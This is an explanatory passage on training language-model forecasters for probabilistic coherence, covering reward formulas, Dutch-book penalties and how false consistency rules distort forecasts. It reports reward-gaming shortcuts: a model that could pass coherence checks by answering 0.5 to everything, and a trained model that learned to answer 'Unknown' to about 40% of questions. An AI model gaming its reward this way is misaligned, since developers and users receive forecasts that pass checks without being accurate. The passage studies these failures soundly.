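The fine-tuned model also left some violations in place. The typical gap fell from about 22 percentage points to 7 for negations, and from 47 to 15 for sets of rival outcomes, so a user who needs exact agreement would still have to project the revised forecasts. The method also needs to be given the right rules. Yuan and colleagues screened the generated questions beforehand, but the reconciling model has no separate step for checking whether a rule is true. They suggest that future systems could learn which events are related and handle looser relationships.

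### Training a forecaster to be coherent

Training on outcomes alone can reduce violations. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes how researchers trained the small model Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions written from news articles, plus 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Most of the questions asked for a name or a place. The model gave an answer and a probability q that it was right, and received a reward of

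2 − (1 − q)² if the answer was right, and −q² if it was wrong.

Coherence is not part of this reward, but arbitrage violations fell on every check except negation, including by 75% on the "and" check. The 15% overall reduction mentioned earlier comes from the paper's appendix, which gives a reduction of only 4% by the frequentist metric. The main text instead gives the arbitrage improvement as 44%.

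Several researchers have proposed rewarding coherence directly. Andrews suggests adding the guaranteed profit from the best Dutch book to the training penalty. This profit can be calculated before outcomes are known, so a developer could train on questions about 2100 now. Paleka and colleagues suggest training a model on the output of ArbitrageForecaster, then repeating the process with the improved model. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* recommends extra rewards for consistent reasoning and for answers to related questions, because a model can often answer a yes-or-no question correctly without reasoning properly.

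A model rewarded only for coherence could score well without knowing anything, because answering 0.5 to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. Paleka and colleagues point this out, but they expect that passing many different checks would be difficult without a consistent picture of the world.

A model could make its forecasts agree without knowing anything about the subject. It could treat every basic question as an independent coin toss, giving a probability of 0.5 to each event, 0.25 to two events both happening, 0.75 to at least one of them happening, and 0.5 to one happening given the other. These answers satisfy all the rules for combining probabilities, as long as the basic questions have no logical connection to each other. The model would only need to recognize how each question combines the basic ones.

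A similar shortcut appeared in practice during the outcome training. When the researchers left out the extra point for a right answer, the model learned to answer about 40% of questions with "Unknown" and almost no confidence, because a correct but unlikely guess would have earned it very little. With the extra point, that share fell to about 4%.

Including the Brier score in the reward penalizes the coin-toss strategy. A forecaster that changes a correct 0.80 to 0.50 adds 0.09 to its expected Brier score, where lower is better. Questions without outcomes can't be scored this way, so training on them needs another way to discourage the strategy. Yuan and colleagues' method does this by penalizing forecasts that move far from the original ones. Andrews likewise recommends using coherence alongside other training signals, not as a replacement for them.

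### How a false rule removes correct distinctions

Real outcomes in the training data don't fully protect a model from a false rule. Suppose a developer trains a model on bills that sponsors can withdraw, and the penalty is the squared error on "pass" and "voted down" plus the squared gap between their total and 1. If a and b are the two answers, the model does best by minimizing

(a − 0.55)² + (b − 0.35)² + (a + b − 1)².

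The solution is about 0.583 and 0.383. These add up to 0.967, which leaves a 0.033 chance of withdrawal instead of the correct 0.10. With these weights, the model learns to leave withdrawal only a third of its true probability, whatever that is. If the sponsor has threatened to withdraw the bill and the true chance is 0.40, the model leaves 0.13. The error is therefore largest for the bills where a warning would be most useful.

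The same could happen with deadlines. A developer who treats "by 2035" and "before 2035" as paraphrases rewards the model for ignoring the difference. The model may then ignore it in other questions, including ones where the extra year matters a great deal.

Paleka et al. and Andrews both raise the possibility that a second model could invent checks the forecaster is likely to fail. This would make it harder for the forecaster to rely on shortcuts such as answering 0.5. But like any deliberate search for violations, it would favor faulty questions, so someone would have to screen the questions more strictly as the forecaster improved.

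Correcting a model's forecasts afterward is easier to undo than training the model. If the developer keeps the original 0.55 and 0.35, anyone who later learns about withdrawal can restore them, whereas a model trained on the false rule no longer produces those numbers. Training also makes the checks less useful as a test, because a model trained on them may pass without becoming more accurate, as the negation version of ArbitrageForecaster did. A developer who trains on some checks therefore needs to hold back others, along with a set of questions whose outcomes are known.
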